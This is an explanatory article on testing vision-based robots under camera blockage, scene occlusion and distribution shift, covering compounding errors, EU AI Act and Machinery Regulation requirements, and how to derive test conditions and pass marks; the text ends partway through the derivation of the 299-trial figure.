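# Robustness testing of vision-based robots under occlusion and distribution shift

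## What do occlusion and distribution shift mean for a robot that sees by camera?

A vision-based robot uses images from one or more cameras to decide how to move. Examples include robot arms that pick parts out of bins, wheeled robots that carry goods, humanoids, and self-driving cars. In most of them, a neural network interprets the images. Engineers train the network on many example images or on recordings of people doing the task, and it works best on images that resemble those examples. Two common problems are occlusion and distribution shift. Occlusion, in everyday usage, is anything that keeps the camera from seeing what matters. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Robustness testing means creating these conditions on purpose, in simulation or on a real robot, and measuring what the robot does.

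An imaginary wheeled robot carries goods along warehouse aisles where people also walk and work. It drives at 1.5 m/s, about a brisk walking pace, and detects people by camera. It has to stop when a person is close.

### From the lens to the wheels

The University of York review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) models autonomous systems in four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. An image in the warehouse robot passes through all four.

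Light from the aisle passes through a protective window and a lens, where dirt, water, glare or a stray piece of tape can hide part of the scene before the light reaches the sensor. The sensor turns the light into an array of numbers many times a second. In a dark aisle it collects little light, and the numbers get noisy. If the robot moves during the exposure, the image blurs. A fault in the cable or the video compression can corrupt frames, drop them, or freeze the feed on the last good one. A frozen frame is especially troublesome because the image is clear but out of date, so an aisle that was empty a moment ago still looks empty.

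Kar, Yeo and colleagues, in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, sorted such troubles by origin (focus, camera motion, lighting, video transmission, weather, viewpoint, sensor noise and objects in the way) and built 20 artificial versions for testing vision models. They argue that earlier test sets applied blur or fog evenly over the whole image, as real blur and fog do not. Their fog follows the standard optical formula

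I = R·t + A·(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

where R is the clear image at a given pixel, A the brightness of the fog itself, d the distance to whatever the pixel shows, and β the thickness of the fog. With β at 0.1 per metre, 61% of the light from a person 5 m away reaches the camera, and 14% of the light from a person 20 m away. An evenly greyed-out test image would miss this, and it is the distant person whom a moving robot most needs to detect early.

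In the next stage, understanding, a perception model turns the image into statements such as "person, four metres ahead, slightly left". A planner then decides where to drive. Many newer robots merge the two stages into a *policy*, a learned program that turns camera images and other inputs into robot actions. A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is a policy built on a model that already relates images to text, so it can take a written instruction ("put the cup on the shelf") along with the images. A different kind of failure can occur here, in which the image is flawless but the output is wrong because nothing like that image appeared in training.

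The way policies handle time adds to this problem. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that widely used policies often take in only the latest one or two frames, so an object hidden behind another disappears from the policy's input within a few frames. Many policies also produce a sequence of actions from one observation and carry out the first part of it, for up to 0.5 to 1 second in some leading systems, before they process a new image. Anything that enters the view during that time does not affect the policy's output.

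In the last stage, the controller converts the chosen movement into commands for the motors. Delay is the main concern at this stage. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, that the body and its surroundings keep changing while the computer works, so a target that was right for the image can be out of date when the motors start to turn.

### A blocked camera and a hidden person

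The everyday word "occlusion" covers two problems that need different tests. *Camera blockage* is the loss of image content at the camera itself, through dirt, water, glare, a cover, or missing or frozen frames. *Scene occlusion* occurs when one object hides another from a working camera.

Mud on the warehouse robot's lens covers the same pixels even when the robot turns, so software can in principle detect it. When a pallet hides a worker, the image is still sharp and well lit, so no check of image quality will flag the problem. The robot instead needs a second camera at another angle, a stored record that someone walked behind the pallet two seconds ago, or a rule to slow down at blind corners. A robot can also block its own view. The *Physical AI* survey by Gao and colleagues notes that an arm reaching for a cup can hide the cup from the robot's camera.

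The choice of test image also matters. A common shortcut for simulating occlusion had been to delete random patches of pixels, which imitates dirt on the lens passably but a pallet poorly. Kar and colleagues instead move the virtual camera until one object naturally covers another, such as a plant in front of a fridge. A good score on one type of test is weak evidence of how a robot will perform on the other.

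Fog and airborne dust reduce contrast without covering the lens or putting one solid object in front of another, so they fit neither definition of occlusion well. They belong with distribution shift, though the US investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance system in poor visibility covers them together with glare.

### When the world stops resembling the training data

Let x be the image and y the correct answer for it, such as "person" or "no person", or the right way to steer. The training data have a mix of images, p(x), and a relation between images and correct answers, p(y|x), and either can change after training.

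In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the probability of each label given an input, p(y|x), does not. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. The correct label for a person is still "person", but the image looks unlike anything in the training set.

In *concept shift*, p(x) stays the same but p(y|x) changes, so the same image can have a different right answer. Suppose a hospital reassigns a cleaning robot to deliver medicines. The corridors and the puddles on the floor look the same as before, but the robot should now steer around a puddle instead of driving up to it. Because the images have not changed, monitoring them cannot reveal the shift. Someone has to compare the robot's outputs with up-to-date correct answers.

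Shifts also differ in speed. The warehouse robot meets a sudden shift when it drives out through a loading door into low evening sun. A camera mount that loosens over several months, making the picture shake a little more each week, causes *data drift*, which is distribution shift that builds up after deployment. Testers can easily imitate the sudden change in light before delivery, but they can imitate the loose mount only if someone has thought of it.

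An input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when it is unlike the training data by some stated measure. The measure is needed because every new image differs a little from the old ones. Being OOD is different from being outside the robot's *operating conditions*, the stated range of places, lighting, speeds and objects for which the robot is meant to be safe (car makers call this the operational design domain). Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference with a traffic-sign reader for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside its operating conditions. The model may also never have learned a rare European sign, which is inside them, because the training data had only a handful of images of it. Even with adequate data, a model can miss a sign because of how its developers tuned the training. A manufacturer can reasonably decline responsibility for the Chinese sign, but not for the other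 two cases.

### Why still pictures do not settle the matter

A robot's mistakes affect what its camera sees next, unlike those of a program that labels photographs. If the warehouse robot steers a little too far left, its next image shows the aisle from that position. Recordings of competent driving contain few such views, so the next output is more likely to be wrong too, and the robot's views move further from its training data. The robot has then caused its own distribution shift, even in good light with nothing blocking the lens. Zeng and colleagues describe this process under its usual name, *compounding errors*.

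In a closed loop, a system's outputs affect its later inputs. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how errors can compound in such a loop. Suppose a policy learns by imitating an expert and errs with probability ε in the situations the expert visits. If its errors didn't affect later inputs, it would make εT errors on average in a run of T steps. But an early error can put the policy into unfamiliar situations for all the remaining steps. The first error can occur at any of the T steps and lead to errors on up to T steps, so the expected number can rise as high as T²ε.

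With an error rate of one in a thousand and a run of 300 steps (half a minute at ten decisions a second), the estimate from still images is 0.3 errors per run, while the upper bound is 90. That bound is a worst case, but there are examples of the same quadratic growth. For one sequence-prediction task that Ross and colleagues cite, the exact formula gives about 37 errors. Growth stays close to linear if the policy can recover from a mistake in a few steps and its training covers the situations its own actions lead to. Their method, DAgger, is meant to provide that coverage. The policy acts, an expert supplies the correct action for every situation it reached, and the policy is retrained with those examples added to its training data. This cycle is then repeated.

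The theory can look even worse for robots, because steering angles and joint positions vary continuously. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that there are tasks on which any sufficiently simple policy that learns only from expert recordings makes errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the physical system damps out disturbances on its own. However, they constructed these tasks for the proof, and they also found that more varied demonstrations, or policies that commit to several actions at once, can avoid the exponential growth. Compounding errors are therefore worth testing for, and their size on a given robot has to be measured.

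A driving network's error on recorded images can be a poor predictor of how well it drives. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks and compared each one's steering error on recorded images with its success at driving in a simulator. The correlation was only 0.39 in absolute value among the better half of the models, in a town and weather absent from training. Of two networks with similar prediction errors, one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of its drives. Adding recorded images from cameras angled to the left and right raised the correlation to 0.77, presumably because those views resemble what a car sees once it has gone off course.

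After eight years of better models, driving models still do worse when they have to drive than when they are scored on recorded frames. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined how leading models take ordinary turns at junctions. Four models succeeded in 86–95% of cases under a strict rule when scored one plan at a time on recorded frames. When the same models had to drive the turns in photorealistic simulators, they passed 9–68%, depending on model and simulator, even though the rule was more lenient. Recorded human drives passed 88–100%.

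That comparison mixes different scenes as well as different rules, so not all of the drop comes from the loop. In a cleaner comparison within a single simulator, one model's planned path inside a junction strayed more than a metre from the human's on 2–3% of frames when it started from positions a human driver had reached, and on 12% when it started from positions the model had reached itself. Very small errors can decide the outcome. When Gao and colleagues rotated the car by 4° at the junction entry, three models failed between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed, though each model failed only when the car pointed to one particular side. A lane-keeping model that passed 19% of turns in one simulator reached 51% after extra training on recordings and 76% after DAgger, which trained it on its own driving.

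Tests on still pictures remain useful, because they take little effort and a person detector that fails on photographs will not do better on a moving robot. But to learn how the robot behaves, testers need *rollouts*, which are complete attempts at a task by a real or simulated robot. They run one batch under normal conditions and another with a *perturbation*, a controlled change to the input, the scene or the robot, often at several levels of severity. *Relative robustness* is the success rate with the perturbation divided by the rate without it. If a robot arm places its part in 80 of 100 normal rollouts and in 60 of 100 with a smeared lens, its relative robustness is 75%.

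### Doing the job and protecting people

*Robustness* means keeping performance within stated limits under stated disturbances. A maker who calls a robot robust without giving the limits and the disturbances is making a claim that no test could refute. *Resilience* means limiting harm and recovering after performance is lost. The warehouse robot is robust to a given amount of dirt on its lens if it can still detect people through it. If it can't, but slows down, stops, and resumes work after somebody wipes the lens, it is resilient.

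This kind of resilience requires extra components. A *run-time monitor* watches the robot during operation and raises an alarm when some score passes a threshold. The robot then switches to a *fallback*, a behaviour that is meant to bring it to a *safe state*, in which it poses an acceptably low risk. For the warehouse robot, the safe state is usually standing still, but stopping isn't safe for every robot. An arm that freezes while pinning someone against a table keeps pinning them, and a humanoid that cuts power to its legs falls over.

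Most research on robot learning concerns the policy, which carries out the task. Safety engineers care first about the *safety function*. DGUV, the German statutory accident insurance body, uses the definition from the machinery standard EN ISO 12100, which is a function of a machine whose failure can immediately increase the risk. Stopping when a person is near is an example. Such functions have traditionally run on simple, separate hardware, but software can now perform them, and the European Union's Machinery Regulation defines a safety component as "a physical or digital component, including software". If the warehouse robot's stop depends on a neural network that finds people in camera images, that network is part of a safety function.

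Task policies and person detectors need different tests because their failures have different consequences. A policy that botches one delivery in twenty may still be worth buying, and a success rate over many rollouts describes it well enough. That failure rate would be too high for a person detector meant to protect workers. Its testers need to know how often it misses someone, how quickly the robot stops, and what happens when part of the system breaks. Engineers express the reliability of the control system behind such a safety function as a *performance level*, a grade from a to e defined in ISO 13849.

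A task score can rate a robot as robust when it is unsafe. A robot that completes every delivery with half its view blocked gets full marks, even on runs where it drove past workers it could not detect. Separate software for stopping does not remove this danger if it uses the same camera as the steering software, because one patch of mud blocks the view for both.

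## What do laws and standards demand when a robot's view fails?

A robot sold in Europe comes under two main European Union laws. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets rules for AI systems according to the harm they could do. The Machinery Regulation covers machines in general and applies from 20 January 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how the two interact. These laws set out the results a manufacturer has to achieve, but leave figures, such as how much of a lens dirt may cover or how many people a detector may miss in poor light, to technical standards. Committees are still drafting many of these standards.

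### Article 15 of the AI Act, clause by clause

Article 15 applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives its five paragraphs in full.

Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. "Appropriate" has no numerical definition. The consistency requirement is stricter. A robot that detects people well when delivered, but badly after two years of scratches on its camera window, does not meet it.

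Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The law therefore gave manufacturers an obligation to make their systems robust before there was an agreed way to measure robustness.

Paragraph 3 requires the manufacturer to declare the system's accuracy, and the metric used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Because this paragraph covers only accuracy, the maker of the warehouse robot could satisfy it by publishing only a detection rate for clean lenses. Article 13 mostly fills this gap by requiring the instructions to give the level of robustness that the maker tested and any foreseeable circumstances that could lower it.

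Paragraph 4 deals most directly with a failing view. It requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, both inside the system and in its surroundings. A dead camera is a fault inside the system, and mud on the lens comes from the surroundings. A pallet that hides a worker is harder to classify, because neither the camera nor the pallet is faulty. Recital 75, in the Act's explanatory preamble, helps a little because its examples include "unexpected situations". Recitals are not strictly binding, but Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, note that they have carried great authority in the EU's Court of Justice.

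The same paragraph names technical redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as one way robustness "may" be achieved, so a second camera is optional. Recital 75 gives an example of a fail-safe plan, a mechanism that safely interrupts operation when certain anomalies occur or the system leaves set boundaries. In robotics terms, this is a run-time monitor with a fallback. Redundancy can also add little protection in practice, as when the same low sun blinds two identical cameras mounted side by side.

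The end of paragraph 4 requires makers of systems that keep learning after sale to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose the warehouse robot retrains itself every night on the day's drives and labels each aisle where it did not stop as empty. Each aisle where it missed a worker then becomes a training example of an empty aisle. This clause does not cover compounding errors in a robot with a fixed policy, because such a robot learns nothing after sale. Those errors come under the general duty of resilience, if anywhere.

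Paragraph 5 covers outsiders who try to alter the system's behaviour, for instance with images designed to make the model err. Nolte and colleagues read paragraph 4 as covering accidents and paragraph 5 as covering attacks. On this reading, paragraph 4 applies if a cleaner accidentally leaves tape over the lens, but paragraph 5 applies if someone puts it there to blind the robot, even though the image is the same. The EU's older Cybersecurity Act counts both accidents and attacks as cyberthreats, and Nolte and colleagues expect the mismatch to cause legal uncertainty.

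### Which robots are high-risk, and from when

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including hiring, law enforcement and emotion recognition, so a shop robot that infers customers' feelings from their faces would qualify. More often, a robot qualifies because its AI system is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws, or is itself such a product, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale.

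The Omnibus redefined a safety component as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or automation qualifies only if its failure would endanger health and safety. The warehouse robot's person detector qualifies because of its purpose. Its route planner exists to deliver goods, but it may still qualify because a planning error could send the robot into someone. A separate emergency stop weakens the case for counting the planner as a safety component only if the stop does not rely on the planner's camera.

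The rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, and those for products a year later. The EU postponed both dates because standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Robot | How Article 15 reaches it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Shop robot that infers emotions | Directly, as a listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| Surgical robot with an AI safety component | Directly, alongside medical device law | 2 August 2028 |
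| Warehouse robot, factory arm or working humanoid with high-risk AI | Through additions to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| Self-driving car | Through vehicle approval rules, as far as they take it up | No fixed date |

A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a surgical robot before August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the new rules, as long as the design does not change significantly. A manufacturer that retrains the vision network will have to judge whether that is a significant change.

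The table's machinery row reflects the Omnibus, which moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the list of product laws in Annex I of the AI Act. Section A laws apply together with the Act's full requirements for high-risk AI, while only a few of the Act's articles apply to products under Section B. Article 15 therefore does not apply directly to machinery, and the provisions that still do are mainly the classification rule, a new article on real-world testing and the Act's final provisions.

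In exchange, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. Those requirements must reflect the relevant parts of the AI Act, including the section that contains Article 15, and give a consistent level of protection.

Opinions differ on how this will affect safety. *AI Omnibus deal*, by the digital-rights network EDRi, opposed the deal as a rollback of AI safeguards. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks, says the aim is to reorganise the obligations without dropping them, and that the result depends on what the delegated acts contain. The official text supports EUROGIP on the aim, but the words "relevant" and "reflect" give the Commission considerable discretion. Until the Commission uses it, nobody can say whether robots will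 face a weaker version of Article 15 or a more precise one.

Uncertainty about the term "self-evolving" could also keep many camera-based robots out of the high-risk class. The Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment of safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. Many manufacturers train a person detector in advance and freeze it before sale, so it no longer evolves in any ordinary sense. In an online commentary, Cristal Standards (2025) noted that the Regulation does not explicitly define the phrase in technical terms, and argued that it covers more than many technologists would assume.

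### What machinery law requires of the robot

According to IBF Solutions, a trade source on machinery safety, industry representatives also asked for this law's AI provisions to be delayed by at least 24 months. The starting date is still 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly paper written after the Omnibus. That leaves about eighteen months in which the Regulation's general requirements apply to camera-based safety functions while the new AI requirements may still be missing.

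The general requirements oblige the manufacturer to consider the conditions it foresees, reasonably foreseeable misuse, and foreseeable abnormal situations. Dust in a warehouse and low sun through a loading door are easy to foresee. The manufacturer must first remove hazards by design, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about any remaining risk. An instruction to wipe the lens every morning is therefore no substitute for a robot that slows down or stops when the lens is dirty. If the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the Regulation requires the machine to come as close to it as possible.

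Control systems must withstand the stresses of operation and outside influences, both intended and unintended. Hardware faults, errors in the control logic and foreseeable human mistakes must not lead to hazardous situations. The clause most relevant to a blocked camera requires protective devices to "remain fully effective or give a stop command". A camera system that detects people in order to stop the robot is a protective device. If mud covers a third of its view, it is no longer fully effective and must trigger a stop, which requires the system to detect the mud. The clause is less useful when a worker is behind a pallet, because the camera still works as well as before. The duty to deal with the blind corner has to come from the risk assessment.

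Machines that combine some autonomy with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at any time. The manufacturer must prevent changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes the machine makes while learning. Software-based safety systems in such machines must record data on their safety-related decisions, and those data must remain available for a year. The requirement does not specify whether the data include camera images. Without images, an investigator would struggle to tell whether a dirty lens or a bad prediction caused a failure.

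Autonomous mobile machines, such as the warehouse robot, must work in an enclosed and protected zone or carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby, and some must do both. Where relevant, they also need a remote supervisor, who may stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. The supervisor may do this only while the protective devices are working and the machine's working area is visible to them, directly or indirectly. A supervisor whose only view is through the robot's own muddy camera therefore may not restart it remotely. Read literally, the condition also rules out a remote stop, which can hardly be the intention. The robot's own control system must perform the safety functions by itself, whatever the supervisor orders.

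### When every part works as designed

Safety engineering developed around component failures. Designers have to make sure the machine stops when a cable snaps, a relay sticks or a memory chip flips a bit. Duplicate parts help because two relays rarely stick at the same moment.

A person detector can fail without anything breaking. Suppose a worker in a dark coat stands in front of a dark rack and the network outputs "no person". The camera, the cable and the processor all work, and the software runs as its developers wrote it. An identical replacement unit or a duplicate running in parallel would make the same mistake.

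ISO 21448 (2022), the car industry's standard on the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), covers harm from a system that works as designed but cannot cope with the situation. Its companion standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic parts. ISO 21448 has engineers look for a design's weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, such as glare or unusual clothing. They sort situations by whether they are known or unknown, and safe or hazardous. They address known hazards by improving the design or restricting where the vehicle may operate. They must search for unknown hazards through simulation and driving until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

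Camera blockage falls on both sides of this division, because a cracked lens is a component fault, while a low sun is a condition that an intact camera cannot handle. Scene occlusion and distribution shift fall almost entirely on ISO 21448's side. The Machinery Regulation covers both kinds of failure because its risk assessment applies to hazards whatever their cause. But ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles, so a robot maker who follows it is using a method from another industry.

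### Is "robustness" too vague to enforce?

The AI Act does not define robustness. Nolte and colleagues identify four difficulties in applying Article 15, each of which affects robots. The legal terms do not correspond exactly to those used in machine-learning research. The Act regulates whole systems, while researchers mostly test models, and those tests leave out a robot's lens wiper, second camera and brakes. The Act does not define "lifecycle" or "consistent". Article 15 also does not specify what role accuracy plays in measuring robustness.

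For example, one detector might find 99 of 100 people through a clean lens and 95 through a dirty one, while another finds 90 and 89. The second has better relative robustness because it keeps 99% of its clean-lens detection rate, against 96% for the first, but it misses 11 people through the dirty lens while the first misses 5. An inspector could defend ranking either detector first under Article 15.

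In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that robustness is not a fixed property of a system. A claim of robustness has to name the performance that should stay stable ("robustness of what"), the disturbances it should survive ("robustness to what"), and a tolerance. The choice of performance measure depends on which error does more harm. A video filter for children should block all harmful content, even if it also blocks some acceptable films. A shoplifting detector may raise false alarms if it catches most thieves. The warehouse robot's person detector resembles the shoplifting detector, since a needless stop wastes a few seconds and a missed person can lead to an injury.

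A defender of the Act can answer that a single law for exam marking, credit scoring and surgical robots has to be general, and that standards should supply the detail. If the Commission accepts a European standard as *harmonised*, authorities presume that products that follow it comply with the law. Tamponi and colleagues accept this division but doubt that general standards alone are enough. They propose general standards for shared principles and terms, sector standards that name the relevant risks, and an open repository of test methods to which manufacturers can contribute. In its request for standards, the Commission acknowledges the need for sector specifications where appropriate.

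The existing standards are general. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, and its first part, a 2021 technical report, surveys assessment methods and lists metrics. According to Tamponi and colleagues, the report describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances, which no camera could do in total darkness.

The second part, from 2023, covers formal methods, which prove mathematically how a network behaves over a range of inputs. For example, a proof might establish that changing the brightness of a given image by up to 10% never changes the network's output from "person" to "no person". The guarantee holds only for that image, and a pallet blocking the view is much harder to describe as a range of pixel values than a change in brightness. Part 3 is in preparation, and Tamponi and colleagues expect it to add tests and metrics.

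The European standards are late. The Commission asked for them by 30 April 2025, and the EU cited their delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The central standard for this subject, prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness, was still under development in December 2025. As of August 2026, EUROGIP found no harmonised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation either. Until some exist, robot makers may rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act, once those are ready. The argument for general rules is sound in principle, but the sector standards it depends on have yet to appear for robots. The delegated acts for machinery would be an obvious place to start.

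### Spain's guideline

To help manufacturers in the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency published a guideline on robustness (AESIA, 2025), which grew out of the country's pilot scheme for testing AI under supervision. The guideline is not legally binding, and it predates the Omnibus.

The core of AESIA's guidance is a six-step procedure. The manufacturer sets robustness goals and chooses metrics, plans experiments, runs them, analyses the results against the metrics, interprets the findings, and decides whether the system is robust enough. If it is not, the manufacturer returns to whichever step caused the shortfall. AESIA leaves the thresholds to the manufacturer, who must derive them from the system's purpose and risks.

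AESIA also adopts four properties from the formal-methods literature. *Stability* and *sensitivity* concern how much the output may change when the input changes a little, and *relevance* concerns which inputs drive the output. *Reachability* suits robots best because it applies to systems that act and then observe the result. It concerns whether a series of decisions can lead to a given state, either a goal or a failure. For the warehouse robot, one failure state would be "moving, with a person less than a metre ahead".

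AESIA also wants manufacturers to test on the computing hardware the customer will use, because a slower processor can reduce robustness even when the model is unchanged. This advice applies well to the warehouse robot, which at 1.5 m/s travels another 30 cm before it can react if processing takes an extra 200 milliseconds.

Other parts of the guideline fit robots poorly. Its two worked examples are a program that detects false reports and one that ranks employees for promotion. To test the first, the manufacturer changes 5% of the words in a report at random and checks whether the classification stays the same. The guideline has no equivalent example for a covered lens. It also recommends that a system whose robustness is compromised should alert the people responsible, and shut down automatically if they do not respond within a safe time. That order makes sense for office software, but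 a warehouse robot has to slow down or stop before it raises the alert, because it would travel 15 metres if it kept driving for ten seconds while waiting for an answer.

### The United States and China

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 15. Employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm, and robot makers mostly follow voluntary industry standards, including a national version of the international robot standard ISO 10218. Carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the regulator can demand a recall if it later finds a safety defect. For example, the federal investigation into how Tesla's driver-assistance system performs in poor visibility began after crashes.

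In 2026 China issued a standards system for humanoid robots and embodied AI, which includes a branch on safety and ethics. This gives China the kind of sector focus that Tamponi and colleagues want for Europe. But the system is a plan of which standards to write, so a humanoid maker who needs a limit for a blocked camera has to wait for the individual standards.

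## How does a written requirement become a test with a pass mark?

The Machinery Regulation requires a protective device to "remain fully effective or give a stop command", but this wording is not specific enough to test. A tester needs to know what to put on the lens, how much of it, what to measure, and which result counts as a failure. Neither the law nor AESIA's guideline specifies these details, so the manufacturer has to derive them in steps that an inspector can follow.

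### The chain for the warehouse robot

The table shows one such derivation for the warehouse robot, with illustrative figures.

| Step | Choice for the warehouse robot |
|---|---|
| Legal clause | Protective devices remain fully effective or give a stop command |
| Hazard | Dirt on the camera window hides a person, and the robot drives into them |
| Operating conditions | Indoor aisles, up to 1.5 m/s, 100 to 500 lux, adults in any work clothing, up to 20% of the window dirty |
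| Perturbation | Opaque specks on a clear film over the window |
| Severity scale | 0, 5, 10, 20 and 40% of the window covered |
| Measured quantity | Distance between robot and dummy once the robot stands still |
| Pass mark | At every level, fewer than 1% of approaches end less than 0.5 m from the dummy, with 95% confidence |
| Number of trials | 299 per level, without a failure |

A chain that started from the AI Act's duty of resilience in Article 15 could use the same rows below the first.

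The 20% limit has to come from conditions at the site. Suppose the manufacturer photographed camera windows just before cleaning and never found more than 20% of the surface dirty. The test scale still goes up to 40%, because someone will eventually skip a cleaning. At 40%, the robot can also pass by refusing to drive, since it then stays far enough from the dummy.

A robot that never moves would get a perfect score on this measure. The manufacturer therefore needs a second test with its own pass mark, such as completing 95 of 100 deliveries in an empty aisle with 10% of the window covered. Without it, the manufacturer could make the robot stop so readily that warehouse staff would look for a way to disable the function.

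The stopping distance also determines how far away the detector has to find people. If the camera, network and controller take 0.3 seconds to react, the robot covers 0.45 m before it brakes. Braking at 1 m/s² takes another 1.13 m. With the 0.5 m margin, the detector has to find the person at least 2.1 m away. A bench test of the detector at that distance is a useful first check, but only a test of the complete robot can show whether the delay is 0.3 seconds and whether the wheels slip on a dusty floor.

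The 1% is the hardest figure to defend. It should depend on how often the robot approaches people, how often its window is dirty and how badly a collision would injure someone. A robot that makes 200 approaches a shift and fails in 1% of them would fail twice a shift. Certifiers set much stricter limits, expressed as dangerous failures per hour, so passing this test can only be part of the evidence.

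The dummy needs a specification too. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) lists the test pieces that existing standards prescribe. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, uses two cylinders that reflect only 2 to 6% of light and represent a standing and a lying person. IEC 61496-3, for laser scanners and similar sensors, includes a black material that reflects 1.8%, like black corduroy trousers. These pieces suit sensors that respond to any solid object. A network trained on photographs of people may not classify a plain cylinder as a person even through a clean window, so a clothed mannequin is probably a fairer target for a camera. The tester must also check that the network responds to the mannequin as it does to people.

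Memmesheimer and colleagues point out that industrial standards mostly assume healthy adult workers who know the risks of their workplace. Testing a robot for use in a shop would require child-sized dummies as well. In their trials of a library robot and two cleaning robots, safety experts judged each test by a pass criterion set in advance. Without such a criterion, a manufacturer whose robot stopped 0.4 m from the dummy could decide afterwards that 0.4 m was enough.

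### Grading the severity

Vision researchers often grade perturbations from 1 to 5. An influential example is ImageNet-C, a test set that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 artificial corruptions, including noise, blur, snow and fog, to photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Each corruption had five levels of severity. A network's *corruption error* for corruption c is

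CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [A(1,c) + … + A(5,c)]

where E(s,c) is the network's error rate at severity s, and A(s,c) is the error rate of AlexNet, a network from 2012, on the same images. The division adjusts for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others. ResNet-50, a later network, had a corruption error of 66% for fog, meaning that it made about two-thirds as many errors as AlexNet. Its average over all 15 corruptions was 77%.

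Part of that improvement came from ResNet-50's lower error rate on clean images, 24% against AlexNet's 44%. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore defined a relative version, which subtracts the clean error rate from every term to measure only how much corruption raises a network's error rate. They found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet by that measure.

These scores work well for ranking networks, but nobody can work out from a 66% fog score how thick the fog may get before a robot has to stop, because the levels have no fixed physical meaning. *MNIST-C* (2019), a similar test set of handwritten digits, uses a severity chosen to make models perform worse while people could still read the digit, so its scale depends partly on the weaknesses of the models of the time.

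Kar and colleagues calibrated most of their 3D Common Corruptions by image similarity, adjusting each corruption until its images resembled the originals about as closely as those at the matching ImageNet-C level. This makes the two test sets comparable, but these levels represent a loss of similarity rather than a physical quantity such as the amount of fog. For changes of viewpoint and for objects hidden behind others, they varied the physical quantity directly, such as the camera's roll angle or the fraction of the object that was hidden.

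Some recent robot benchmarks state their levels in physical units. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a vision-language-action (VLA) model on simulated household tasks. Their three levels dim the lights to 80, 60 and 40% of normal and turn the external camera by up to 2, 6 and 10 degrees. They warn that level 2 for light and level 2 for the camera are not equally severe in any physical sense.

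Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, tried to put different changes on a common scale. They divide each change by a fixed unit for that parameter, such as 3.48 degrees for the camera's sideways angle or 6.4 cm for its distance. If u₁, u₂ and so on are the results, the severity is

r = √(u₁² + u₂² + …)

and their three levels are r = 2, 4 and 8. At the top level the camera can swing by 27.9 degrees if nothing else about it changes, or by less if it also moves closer. Each test has a level number for comparison, and its values in degrees and centimetres remain on record.

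A safety argument needs physical values so that people can compare the test with the place where the robot works. A warehouse manager can measure the light with a lux meter, and a technician can photograph the window and calculate how much is dirty, but neither can check whether the warehouse stays below "severity 3". A limit of 20% dirt on the window can also go into the instructions for use and the robot's run-time monitor, and it still means the same thing after the manufacturer retrains the network.

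One number is rarely enough to define a test condition, though. Dirt over 20% of the window may do little harm in a corner, but a single blob of that size in the centre can hide a whole person. A lamp behind a worker makes them harder to detect than an equally bright lamp behind the camera. The tester therefore has to vary and record the position and pattern of the dirt and the direction of the light.

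Testing only the most severe level can also miss problems. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, the success rate fell by 19 percentage points when the camera was turned by up to 6 degrees, but by only 14 when it was turned by up to 10. With 80 trials per level, that difference may be due to chance, but it is a reason to test the middle of the range.

### Why 299 trials?

Suppose the robot fails in a share p of all approaches. If the trials are independent, the probability of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p for which this probability is exactly 5%, because any higher rate would make a clean record even less likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for p gives

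p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

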